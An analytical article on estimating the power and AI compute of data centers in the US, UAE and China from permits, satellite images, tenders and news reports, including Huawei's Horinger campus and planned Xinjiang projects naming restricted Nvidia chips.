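Most data centers need an air permit because their backup generators burn diesel. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Fifty 3 MW generators, for example, would suggest a site of about 150 MW if the owner wants to keep everything running in a blackout. Spare generators would make this estimate too high. More often now it is too low because some owners back up only part of the load, a practice Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Colossus had 150 MW of backup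 batteries, according to Tom's Hardware. An analyst wouldn't find these in diesel permits because batteries don't burn fuel.

A permit also doesn't mean that construction has started. Thomas identified 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. By mid-2026, projects with about 32 GW had permits but had not started building their power plants. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, and about 2 GW was operating.

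Grid requests are weaker evidence because a developer can ask several utilities to power one project and build wherever the first connection becomes available. Adding up requests therefore counts some projects more than once. According to Thomas, requests from large customers in Texas grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025. That is far more than the Texas grid has ever supplied at one time, and much of the requested capacity will never be built.

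A power request is better evidence of a site's size the further it has progressed. In Memphis, a customer that wants 5 MW or more must pay for a study of its effects on the grid, and the TVA board had to approve both of xAI's 150 MW requests. MLGW's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that the available supply was "a physics problem, not a political problem". For Colossus 2, MLGW received an initial request for 260 MW, which it never studied, and by May 2025 the talks covered anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. That range is too wide to help much in estimating the site's size. A completed study and a paid-for substation would have been much better evidence.

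Correspondence with regulators can be more current than permits, though it also goes out of date quickly. Court exhibits cited by Pallone include an August 2025 message in which xAI's consultant told Mississippi regulators about a plan for 16 temporary turbines at Colossus 2. Eleven days later there were 18 on site, and by June 2026 there were at least 60. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* cites emails, obtained through a public records request, that put the number at 59, about twice what the company had acknowledged.

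### What analysts can find abroad

China has documents that could serve a similar purpose. Large investment projects there need an energy-conservation review, and some local governments publish approvals that include the expected annual electricity use. If an approval listed 876 GWh a year, the planned average draw would be 100 MW. High-voltage substations need environmental assessments, which can list the transformers' ratings. Provincial grid plans and tenders to buy electricity might also help, although a plan for an industrial park may not identify the data center's share.

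These documents describe plans, so they would have the same weaknesses as American permits. The expected electricity use might assume a full building, even if filling it takes years. It is unclear whether anyone has used them to estimate the size of a Chinese AI site. The permits and tax agreements that Epoch AI describes in its methodology come from American sites.

Substations are also harder to use in China, where many are indoors. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United Arab Emirates also has indoor substations, where a roof protects equipment from the heat. The comparison that worked in Memphis is much less reliable for indoor substations. Gas-insulated equipment takes up far less room than open-air equipment, so two buildings of the same size may have very different capacities, and the analyst can't count the transformers.

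Even an open-air substation near a data centre may supply a different site. Colossus is near a steel mill and a gas-fired power plant, and MLGW's annotated picture showed which substations served xAI. Without such a picture, an analyst studying a Chinese industrial park might have to guess from the route of the cables.

This makes American sites easier to study from abroad than Chinese ones. Someone in Beijing can read MLGW's statements, the permit for Colossus and the filings in the Mississippi lawsuit, and can learn from a Memphis newspaper what xAI paid for electricity. An American studying a site in China can buy equally sharp satellite images but will usually have much less to check them against. American permits can also reveal a project before construction starts. Without permits, an analyst may not notice a site until someone clears the land.

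Even in the United States, much of what outsiders know about Colossus came from opponents who hired aircraft, went to court and requested records. xAI itself disclosed little, and a site with fewer opponents might have attracted none of this work. But the opponents could use courts and public records laws and publish what they found, which analysts of Chinese sites can seldom count on local residents to do.

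## Two sites abroad: Khazna's Ajman campus and Huawei's Horinger campus

Satellite images were enough to check the owner's construction schedule at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. At Horinger, in northern China, Epoch AI used them to estimate the buildings' AI compute, which also required working out which chips were inside.

### Ajman: the announcements and the images

Khazna, an Emirati company that builds and runs data centers, announced the Ajman project on 15 October 2024. It promised 20 data halls of 5 MW each, 100 MW in all, and said construction had begun. The Federation of American Scientists compared this and later announcements with images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

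The first announcement was accurate. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards on the land, five months before Khazna disclosed the location. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October, the day before the announcement, shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. Its resolution of ten metres per pixel is too coarse to identify the strip, but a sharper image from November shows that it was the start of a paved road.

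Satellite images don't support Khazna's next claim, made on 21 April 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end of the plot. A large crew can do a lot in the 18 days between that image and the press release, but images from late May and June show builders still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete slabs. Metal frames neared completion only around 22 August, when part of the eastern end was still exposed. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant those frames, the claim was about four months early.

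The opening date also moved. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months. These dates don't obviously agree, since 15 months from the announcement is January 2026. Khazna may have been counting from the spring of 2024, when the yards appeared, or planning to open some halls before it finished the others. Either way the schedule was short, since the Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Counted from October 2024, that would put the opening between April 2026 and April 2027.

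Khazna's April 2025 update moved the date to December 2026, well inside that range. The company corrected its schedule in the same month that it overstated its progress. But the new date applies only to an "initial project phase", which may not include all 20 halls. An analyst who had relied on the first announcement and entered 100 MW for late 2025 would have been more than a year early, and might still be counting too many halls in December 2026.

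The last image in the sequence, from 13 November 2025, shows the roof well advanced. It is another Sentinel-2 image, far too coarse for counting cooling units, so it cannot be used to check Khazna's own figure of 100 MW. It also predates the new deadline by a year. To find out whether Ajman has opened, an analyst would need a recent high-resolution image showing the cooling units and generators in place, and preferably some sign that they are running.

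### Stargate UAE

The technology company G42 is building a much larger campus in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 GW. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners are to use. AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, describes a satellite photograph of its initial portions. A photograph from that stage shows that the project has a site and that work has started. It can't confirm the 5 GW figure, which comes from the announcement, and it is little evidence of the site's condition in 2026.

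Patel also wrote that up to 500,000 chips would arrive each year, with 20% going to G42 and 80% to American cloud and AI companies. At about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per Blackwell chip, a full year's allowance would need roughly 1.05 GW, enough to fill the first gigawatt if every chip went there. But G42 would hold only 100,000 of those chips. An image of a full campus would therefore be good evidence of how much AI compute is located in the Emirates, but it would reveal little about how much Emirati companies control.

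### Horinger: which buildings to count

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a campus in the Horinger New Area, a development zone in Inner Mongolia about 400 kilometres from Beijing. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that local authorities count 62 data center projects in the zone at various stages. The area attracts them with cheap electricity, at about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and a low mean annual temperature of 6.7 °C.

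Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe three zones on the campus, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In high-resolution images that Epoch AI bought, the North buildings have far fewer cooling towers than the others. On 18 August 2026, one North building had three towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. The equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the cooling was still being installed. Epoch concluded that the North zone holds ordinary servers and left it out.

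This decision greatly affects the result, and an analyst who measured only floor space would have missed the reason for it. It depends on Huawei packing its AI chips densely. If the North zone holds some older AI servers spread thinly over its floors, Epoch's total is a little low.

That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, two in the West and two in the South. Epoch AI used the cooling model it had tested on American sites to estimate the four buildings' combined IT power at 286 MW.

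According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch also compared the cooling estimate with the power of the campus substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. It falls between the two, which is reassuring. It is less so if these are limits on the power of the whole site, because the substation has to run the cooling as well as the computers. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 304 MW would support about 253 MW of IT power, and with 1.4 only about 217 MW. Xataka doesn't say whether Epoch had already allowed for this. The generators are a looser guide, since an owner may back up only part of the load.

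The climate could cause an error in the opposite direction. A cooling tower can remove more heat when the air is cool and dry, so towers in Inner Mongolia may cool more computers than the same towers in Texas.

### From 286 MW to 170 MW

Epoch AI's database entry for the campus, *Huawei Horinger*, lists 170 MW of IT power. This is lower than the cooling estimate partly because one of the four buildings hasn't opened, but the entry's figure for all four is 216 MW, still 70 MW below the estimate.

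The missing 70 MW almost certainly comes from an allowance for empty racks. Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. So the 170 MW is an estimate of the power that installed equipment can draw. If full, the three open buildings could support about 224 MW and, at the same ratio of compute to power, would hold about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

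It is hard to tell whether the allowance is right for Huawei, because the 76% is an average over dozens of projects with different owners, including banks and telecoms companies. Huawei might fill an AI building much faster than a bank fills a storage hall, or it might be waiting for chips.

Epoch AI looked for signs of activity in seven high-resolution images to decide which buildings were open, including vapour plumes, moving fans and parked cars. Cooling towers release water vapour, which condenses into a visible plume in cold weather. Moving fans leave coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades turn in between.

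| Building | Evidence | Start | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Moving fans in June 2025, vapour in March 2026 | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | Moving fans and parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | Moving fans | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | Official completion filing in September 2026 | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
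| 6 (South) | Under construction in August 2026 | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

Building 5 accounts for about half of the compute that Epoch counts as operating, and the only evidence that it is running is one image from 18 August, which shows a finished building with some fans turning. The fans are stronger evidence than a finished exterior alone, which at Abilene did not show that the buildings had started up. But engineers also run fans while testing a cooling system, and the fans would turn just the same if only a fifth of the racks were working. If Building 5 was still in testing that day, the campus had closer to 41,000 H100e than 81,000.

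For Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government announcement that reported a "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September and described it as a step towards operation. Epoch added three months for installing the servers. The filing is good evidence of when construction ended, but it contains no information about chips.

### How Epoch inferred the chips

Huawei hasn't published a list of the chips at Horinger. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents indicating that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which link hundreds of chips for training and running large models. Huawei's cloud division gave some supporting detail at a trade fair in August 2025. According to Gizmochina (2025), the division listed its computing hubs as Gui'an, Ulanqab, Wuhu and "Horqin", probably a misspelling of Horinger. It also said that the Gui'an site ran the CloudMatrix 384, the system of linked Ascend 910C chips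 that SemiAnalysis analysed.

These disclosures make the 910C a likely candidate for Horinger, but they don't show that any are installed there. Gizmochina also describes 432 linked systems that form a cluster of 160,000 chips and have run for more than two years. Huawei launched the 910C only in 2025, according to Xataka, so Gizmochina probably confused the largest cluster the design allows with one already running.

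Epoch therefore inferred which chips each building holds from the date it opened. It assumed that chips enter use four months after they are sold, and used its own quarterly estimates of Huawei's sales to work out the mix of chips Huawei was selling four months before each opening. This gave both the 910C and its predecessor, the 910B, for the first building, and only the 910C for the later ones. By this estimate, the three open buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

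Cottier and Bye rate the 910C at about 0.76 H100e, based on Huawei's disclosures, and estimate a total of 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a much wider spread than the cooling model's error alone would produce.

Epoch also checked the result against its estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of Huawei's own flagship sites. This check would catch an impossibly large total but not an error in the type of chip, because Epoch used the same sales figures to decide which chips to assume were in the buildings.

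Documents seen by ABC Color give an official figure of 146,000 petaflops for the AI computing power deployed in the whole Horinger New Area. Chinese authorities usually state AI computing power at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 delivers about one petaflop. On that basis, the area has nearly 150,000 H100e, and Epoch's estimate for Huawei's campus is a little over half of the total. If the figure refers to 8-bit operations, the whole area has only about 74,000 H100e, less than Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone. ABC Color doesn't give the date or the precision, though 16-bit is more likely. In that case, the official figure is consistent with Epoch's estimate but does not confirm it.

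### Against Colossus 2

News coverage compared Horinger with Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in Epoch's database. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's data, gives Colossus 2's capacity in early November as about 1.11 million H100e, and Horinger has about 7% of that.

Cottier and Bye write that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. This matches the best guess, which is that Colossus 2 has fourteen times Horinger's capacity. But the 90% interval for Horinger runs from about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's capacity, even before allowing for errors in the American figure. A gap of roughly seven times or more is well supported.

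One site is also weaker evidence about China as a whole than the comparison might suggest. After a broad search of the main Chinese hubs, Epoch AI found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and one that the data center operator VNET runs in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. That description already looks out of date for both sites. Epoch's revised estimate for Wuhu is 53,000 H100e, well below Horinger, while Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000, about 50% more than Horinger. Since Epoch changed its Wuhu estimate by almost half in a single update, a ranking of these three sites shouldn't carry much weight.

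### What a megawatt is worth

At Horinger, 170 MW of IT power supports 81,000 H100e, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. A megawatt would run about 714 actual H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used so far, or about 770 if 100,000 H100s need only 130 MW. Horinger's figure is lower because each Huawei chip needs slightly more power than an H100 and delivers about three quarters of its performance.

An analyst can use the ratio to see how the estimate would change if Epoch had the power right but the chips wrong. The table shows the results for the same 170 MW with different chips. It assumes that an H20 needs half the power of an H100, and that a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as 2.5 H100e, the figure Cottier and Bye use.

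| Chips in the racks | IT power per chip | H100e per MW | H100e in 170 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.7 kW | 214 | 36,000 |
| Ascend 910C with some 910B (Epoch's estimate) | 1.5 kW | 476 | 81,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 714 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.1 kW | 1,190 | 202,000 |

Assuming H100s would overstate Horinger's computing power by half. Assuming the newest Nvidia chips, as Epoch would by default for an American hall of the same age, would give two and a half times Epoch's figure. Assuming H20s would give less than half of Epoch's figure. The highest estimate in the table is more than five times the lowest, while the cooling model is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4.

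The rows are not equally likely. Huawei has strong reasons to fill its own campus with its own chips, and 170 MW of smuggled B200s would mean that Nvidia's main Chinese competitor was housing about 80,000 Nvidia chips. The H20 is harder to dismiss, because Epoch now believes that Huawei's Wuhu campus contains about 84,000 H20s. With Wuhu's mix of chips, which provides about 270 H100e per megawatt, Horinger would have about 46,000 H100e.

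The ratio varies even for a single type of chip. Epoch's figures for the VNET campus, which it also believes is full of 910Cs, come to 557 H100e per megawatt, 17% more than at Horinger. The few 910Bs at Horinger explain only a little of this difference, and the rest probably comes from different assumptions about servers and other equipment. Using the ratio from one Chinese site to estimate another is therefore likely to produce an error of at least 17%.

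A newer chip can also lower the number of H100e per megawatt. Epoch expects Building 6, which can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and applies the same 76% occupancy. The resulting 76,000 chips would add 37,000 H100e, or about 0.49 H100e per chip, compared with 0.76 for the 910C. Because the building would use 135 MW, it would have only about 270 H100e per megawatt, and the figure for Horinger as a whole would fall from 476 to about 400 in early 2028. An analyst who assumed that the site would keep using 910Cs would estimate about 64,000 H100e from the same 135 MW. This comparison leaves out memory and how well the chips work together, and Huawei might well prefer the 950DT for those reasons.

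The projection of 141,000 H100e for early 2028 depends on this one building, whose opening date is estimated from the average time Huawei took to complete earlier ones. Epoch AI also mentions a report that the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings, but treats that phase as unconfirmed. In August 2026 the site planned for Building 3 was still empty.

### Z.AI's gigawatt

According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that the Chinese AI developer Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, had finished building a 1 GW data center that used only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. The site would be much larger than Horinger. Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person, who didn't identify the chip supplier. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) describes the effect on the company's share price the next day.

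At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 476,000 H100e, almost six times Horinger's total and more than 40% of Colossus 2's. If the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, the figure drops to 340,000 at a peak PUE of 1.4. Neither figure is a reasonable estimate of what Z.AI had in July, for two reasons that don't depend on satellite images.

The first is the supply of chips. Z.AI has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025 and can't legally buy from Nvidia. It says it trained its latest model entirely on Huawei's chips. A gigawatt could power about 670,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or 480,000 if the gigawatt includes overheads. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 in 2026 for all its customers. Z.AI could also use chips from Cambricon, a smaller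 Chinese designer, but Cambricon was aiming for only half a million accelerators that year.

Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion for 170 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt, so a full gigawatt would cost around $38 billion. Z.AI was on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Xataka. It had also raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and another company may own the buildings or the chips, but a startup of that size is unlikely to have filled a gigawatt of capacity within a few months.

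The gigawatt figure is best read as the power the site could draw when complete, as Xataka describes it. "Finished building" may mean that the halls and the grid connection are ready. "Partly operating" could mean that almost any share of the site was running. With 910Cs, the site had about 48,000 H100e if a tenth of it was running, or about 7,000 if only one 15 MW hall was.

The reports give only one chip count, and they disagree about what it refers to. The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center* and Tom's Hardware both say that Z.AI has built or operates several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, which describes the company's clusters in general and perhaps includes rented ones. Xataka says that the company has installed at least 10,000 chips at the new site. Xataka probably misread the original, since the other two agree. If Xataka were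 right, the site would be using about 1.5% of its gigawatt of capacity.

Capacity figures for another campus also differ widely, even though analysts have visited it. On 6 August 2026 Envision, a Chinese wind turbine and battery company, opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) described it as complete and in operation, with a planned 2 GW and room for a million chips. Analysts from SemiAnalysis visited in September and found that Envision had built the first 120 MW and planned up to 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays an Al Jazeera study of satellite images, which show farmland and a small village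 in July 2025 and a large complex in their place about 15 months later. It adds that Envision handed over the first phase, of about 200 MW, to customers in late October.

The reports thus give capacities of 2 GW, 800 MW, 200 MW and 120 MW for the same campus, and date its entry into operation more than two months before its handover to customers. The 120 MW figure may leave out cooling that the 200 MW figure includes, though neither report explains the difference. Filled with 910Cs, a 120 MW campus would provide about 57,000 H100e. An analyst who took the 2 GW figure at face value would estimate about 950,000.

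The public evidence for Z.AI's site is weaker than for Galaxy, which at least has images and a visit. The reports trace back to one person, and The Standard's account doesn't give the site's location. Without that, an analyst can't order an image, find the substation or look up the local approvals. Epoch's search of the major hubs is some evidence against a large operating site. If Z.AI had been running more than about 170 MW of 910Cs in one of those hubs, its site should have appeared with Wuhu and Ulanqab among those that match or exceed Horinger. But Z.AI may have built elsewhere, or may be a tenant on a campus that Epoch lists under another company's name.

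Z.AI's accounts may answer part of the question sooner than satellite images do. The company is listed in Hong Kong, so it has to publish them, and hundreds of thousands of chips would appear there as purchases, debts or long-term rental commitments. If the next annual report shows spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars instead of the tens of billions, most of the gigawatt of capacity either has no chips installed or belongs to someone else.

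## Tenders and investment approvals: the planned data centers of Xinjiang and Qinghai

Chinese developers usually leave records of a planned data center before they clear any land, including a local government approval, a tender for servers and sometimes a company filing. These documents can list the type and number of chips, but they describe plans, which may not be carried out. In Xinjiang, in China's far west, the computing power that local officials reported in early 2026 was a small fraction of what developers had planned.

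### Bloomberg's 39 projects

Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (July 2025) draws on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings from Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments there approved plans for 39 data centers with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in total. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* identifies the chips as H100s and H200s. Washington had not licensed either model for sale to China at the time, and the documents did not show how the companies would get them.

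Most of the projects share one compound in Yiwu County, according to Bloomberg's *China's Plans to Make AI a Utility* (2025), a podcast about the investigation. RCR Wireless puts the compound's share at about 70% of the planned computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* converts this to about 80,500 chips, which assumes the compound has the same share of the chips as of the computing power. On that assumption, the Yiwu compound would have almost exactly the same computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus, which Epoch AI estimates at 81,000 H100e. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the Yiwu compound would need about 113 MW of IT power.

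The compound was to house many projects with different owners. The 39 plans average about 2,900 chips each. One of the largest belonged to a company controlled by Nyocor, a wind and solar firm from Tianjin, which planned 625 servers, or 5,000 chips at eight per server. The Decoder reports a first phase of 250 H100 servers, or about 2,000 chips, for rent to the computing provider Infinigence AI. Andy Lin, who led Bloomberg's investigation, put the price of an H100 at around $20,000. At that price, the first phase would cost about $40 million in chips alone, and all 115,000 chips would cost about $2.3 billion.

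Bloomberg also sent a reporter, James Mayger, who spent three days in Xinjiang with the data team's coordinates. He found large buildings of three to five storeys with almost no windows, and construction was still under way. His visit confirmed that the addresses in the papers were real building sites, but it couldn't confirm much more. Mayger said he had never seen a data center before, and none of the eight operators that Bloomberg approached in Yiwu gave an interview. RCR Wireless reported that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services.

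Bloomberg wrote that it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so. Some coverage omitted this caveat, including Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

### What each document proves

An investment approval shows that a developer described a project and that the authorities let it proceed. The developer can name a particular chip in the application without having secured a supply of it. Reuters' December 2025 review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, describes a plan for Burqin county in northern Xinjiang with a budget of 1.86 billion yuan. The plan combines 1,000 servers that use Chinese chips with 100 servers that use H100s or H200s. This wording doesn't establish which Nvidia chip the developer wanted or which it could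 get.

A plan's budget can help show whether it is serious. In October 2025 Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology, a company in Hubei province, filed a plan to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a state telecoms company, at a cost of 307 million yuan, or about 2.4 million yuan ($340,000) per server. These servers sold for roughly $300,000 each on the Chinese market that autumn, so the company had at least budgeted enough to buy them.

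A tender is stronger evidence of demand, because a buyer has written a specification and invited offers. In July 2025 a firm owned by Binhai county, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, sought 48 servers with 384 H200s in total, for delivery by the end of the year. A much larger tender from Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, was harder to believe. It described a 20,000-petaflop hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers using Huawei's 910C chips.

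The parts of the Urumqi plan add up to more than its stated total of 20,000 petaflops. An H200 delivers about one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so the H200s would provide 8,000 petaflops. If each Huawei server holds eight chips, at about three quarters of a petaflop per chip, those servers would add another 27,000. The hub would then have around 35,000 petaflops before counting the gaming cards. Perhaps the server count is wrong, or the stated total covers only a first phase. Either way, an analyst could get very different estimates depending on which line of the tender they used.

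A contract award also shows that a seller has promised to deliver. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists an award to supply four A100s to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026. Such a reseller may have the chips in stock, or it may win the contract first and then fail to find them.

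Only an acceptance record, in which the buyer confirms that the equipment has arrived and works, is good evidence of delivery. The wait between contract and acceptance can distort an estimate of computing power. Hec Technology, a materials supplier in Guangdong province, set up a computing subsidiary in April 2026 and soon announced a contract worth 10 to 12 billion yuan. According to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026), the subsidiary still had to buy, test and install the servers, and its service would start only after the client accepted them. Adding the contract to China's total on the day of the announcement would have counted these servers too early.

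Academic papers can be better evidence that chips are in use than any of these records. In one found by Reuters, researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities reported training an image-detection model on four H200s. This shows they had working chips, but not whether they owned or rented them.

### Whether anyone could get the chips

Bloomberg described its findings to people familiar with American investigations into chip smuggling. None had known about the construction in Xinjiang. They believed there were banned chips in China, but they knew of no network that could obtain more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted chips. Most of the people Bloomberg interviewed said there was no agreed figure.

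The estimate of 25,000 now looks far too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought at least 290,000 H100e into China through 2025, so a national total of 115,000 is no longer implausible. The officials also doubted that anyone could direct so many chips to a single desert compound. That doubt is still reasonable, because smuggled chips reach China through many sellers, and companies in Yiwu would have to outbid buyers in Beijing and Shenzhen.

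Nvidia replied that posting a web page about restricted products is very different from building and operating a data center, and that it does not support or repair such products. Nvidia has an interest in playing down smuggling, because smuggling gives the US government a reason to tighten controls on its sales. But its first point is fair, since an approval does not prove that a data center was built or is operating.

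Lin was surprised that companies were "declaring to the world" in public documents that they would use banned chips. This breaks no Chinese law, but a developer with a dependable illegal supply would have good reason not to advertise it. The plans that name Nvidia chips may therefore come disproportionately from developers who had no supplier yet.

A tender for H200s issued before the January 2026 licensing rule suggests smuggling or rental, while a later one might be an attempt to buy legally.

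### What Yiwu had in 2026

Local officials later published figures that allow a rough comparison. Yu (2026) reports in the official Xinjiang Daily that 17 computing companies had moved into the Yiwu zone by the end of January 2026. The zone had 7,500 petaflops in use, and companies were connecting another 14,500. Its main building covers 35,000 square metres and has a planned capacity of more than 60,000 petaflops.

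At one petaflop per chip, the capacity in use equals about 7,500 H100s, or 9% of the 80,500 Nvidia chips in the plans. With the equipment that companies were still connecting, the share rises to 27%. These percentages are approximate because Yu doesn't give the numerical precision used for the petaflop figures.

Yu also doesn't identify the chips. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026), a state news agency report from May, describes hundreds of servers running in one room of the Yiwu building and says that operators in the northwest now use Huawei and other Chinese chips at scale. State media would be unlikely to report smuggled hardware, so the lack of any mention of Nvidia is only weak evidence that its chips are absent. But the Burqin and Urumqi plans already combined Nvidia and Chinese chips, and the companies in Yiwu may have installed whatever they could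 buy. The buildings that Bloomberg found are real and some of the computers in them work, but it remains unclear whether any sizeable part of the 115,000 Nvidia chips arrived.

The gap between planned and operating capacity was similar in Tuoli, a county in northwestern Xinjiang. By early 2026, companies there had filed plans for 75,000 petaflops and had switched on 12,500, or 17%. Officials expected to reach 30,000 by the end of the year.

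Satellite images could narrow the uncertainty about Yiwu, and Bloomberg already has the compound's coordinates. If the compound had 113 MW of IT power, it should also have a lot of outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI's search for Chinese sites as large as Horinger did not find Yiwu, but it concentrated on the main hubs. Xinjiang is not among the eight hubs that Beijing named in its 2022 programme to move computing west (Kondi 2026, *Hardwired Repression*).

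### Why plans run ahead of construction

Developers have reasons to announce more than they can build. Where support grows with a project's size, they gain by filing a large one early. Local authorities in Yiwu offered free electricity worth up to 20% of a project's energy costs, plus support for construction and operation for up to five years, according to PurePC's *Chiny obchodzą amerykańskie sankcje*, a Polish summary of Bloomberg's findings. In Inner Mongolia, the city of Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers for computing power, as Lian (2026) reports in an official newspaper.

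Officials also gain from these plans. Kondi writes that local governments often cite national programmes to justify their own projects, and Xinjiang has done so with the 2022 programme. Western provinces also sometimes have more wind and solar power than they can use. The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* quotes an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy who says data centers could absorb the surplus. This may explain why Nyocor, a wind and solar company, would plan one. Remina (2026) describes a Xinjiang policy that uses the region's wind and solar resources to promote chosen industries, including computing. An energy company might hope that proposing a data center would help it win approval for a new wind farm, though Bloomberg reported no case of this.

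Investors can reward a company for announcing a contract long before any server arrives. When Hec announced its third contract in two months worth more than 10 billion yuan, its shares rose by as much as 7.4% and closed up 3.0%, while the Shanghai market fell 2.1%, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026). The contracts may well be sound, but a company whose shares rise on news of a contract has little reason to wait until it has the chips before announcing it.

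Officials are still publishing new targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (June 2026) calls for a cluster of at least 10,000 chips at a joint Chongqing–Xinjiang base. An analyst should treat this plan as they would the 39 approvals, and check whether the cluster overlaps with a project that a Xinjiang county has already filed.

### Idle data centers

Few public figures show how many installed chips are idle, and most of them cover a single zone. At the end of January 2026, about two thirds of the equipment that Yu reports for Yiwu was not yet in use because companies were still connecting it. The 76% rack occupancy reported for Horinger is another example. Neither figure gives an idle rate for China as a whole, and an occupied rack may contain idle chips.

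The reasons for idleness also change. In May 2026 a local official told Xinhua that Yiwu's machines were "waiting for" people, since the equipment had arrived before enough trained staff. Three customers were competing for one company's computing power, so a lack of demand was not the cause. Hec's contracts also suggest strong demand by the middle of the year. An idle rate from one year could therefore be badly wrong for the next.

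Distance limits which customers can use the western sites. Data takes about 50 milliseconds to travel between Chongqing and Hami, the city that administers Yiwu. That is too slow for uses such as autonomous driving. Developers can still train models there, because training doesn't require quick replies to distant users.

### Reading procurement records in bulk

Other investigators search procurement records for the names of restricted chips. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 records for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. In April of that year, Reuters had found 10 buyers in hundreds of tenders, according to investingLive. The two lists may overlap, so adding them could count some buyers twice.

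In a later search of contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, and many used regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS says the number almost certainly understates the true volume, partly because the search counted only chips named in a document.

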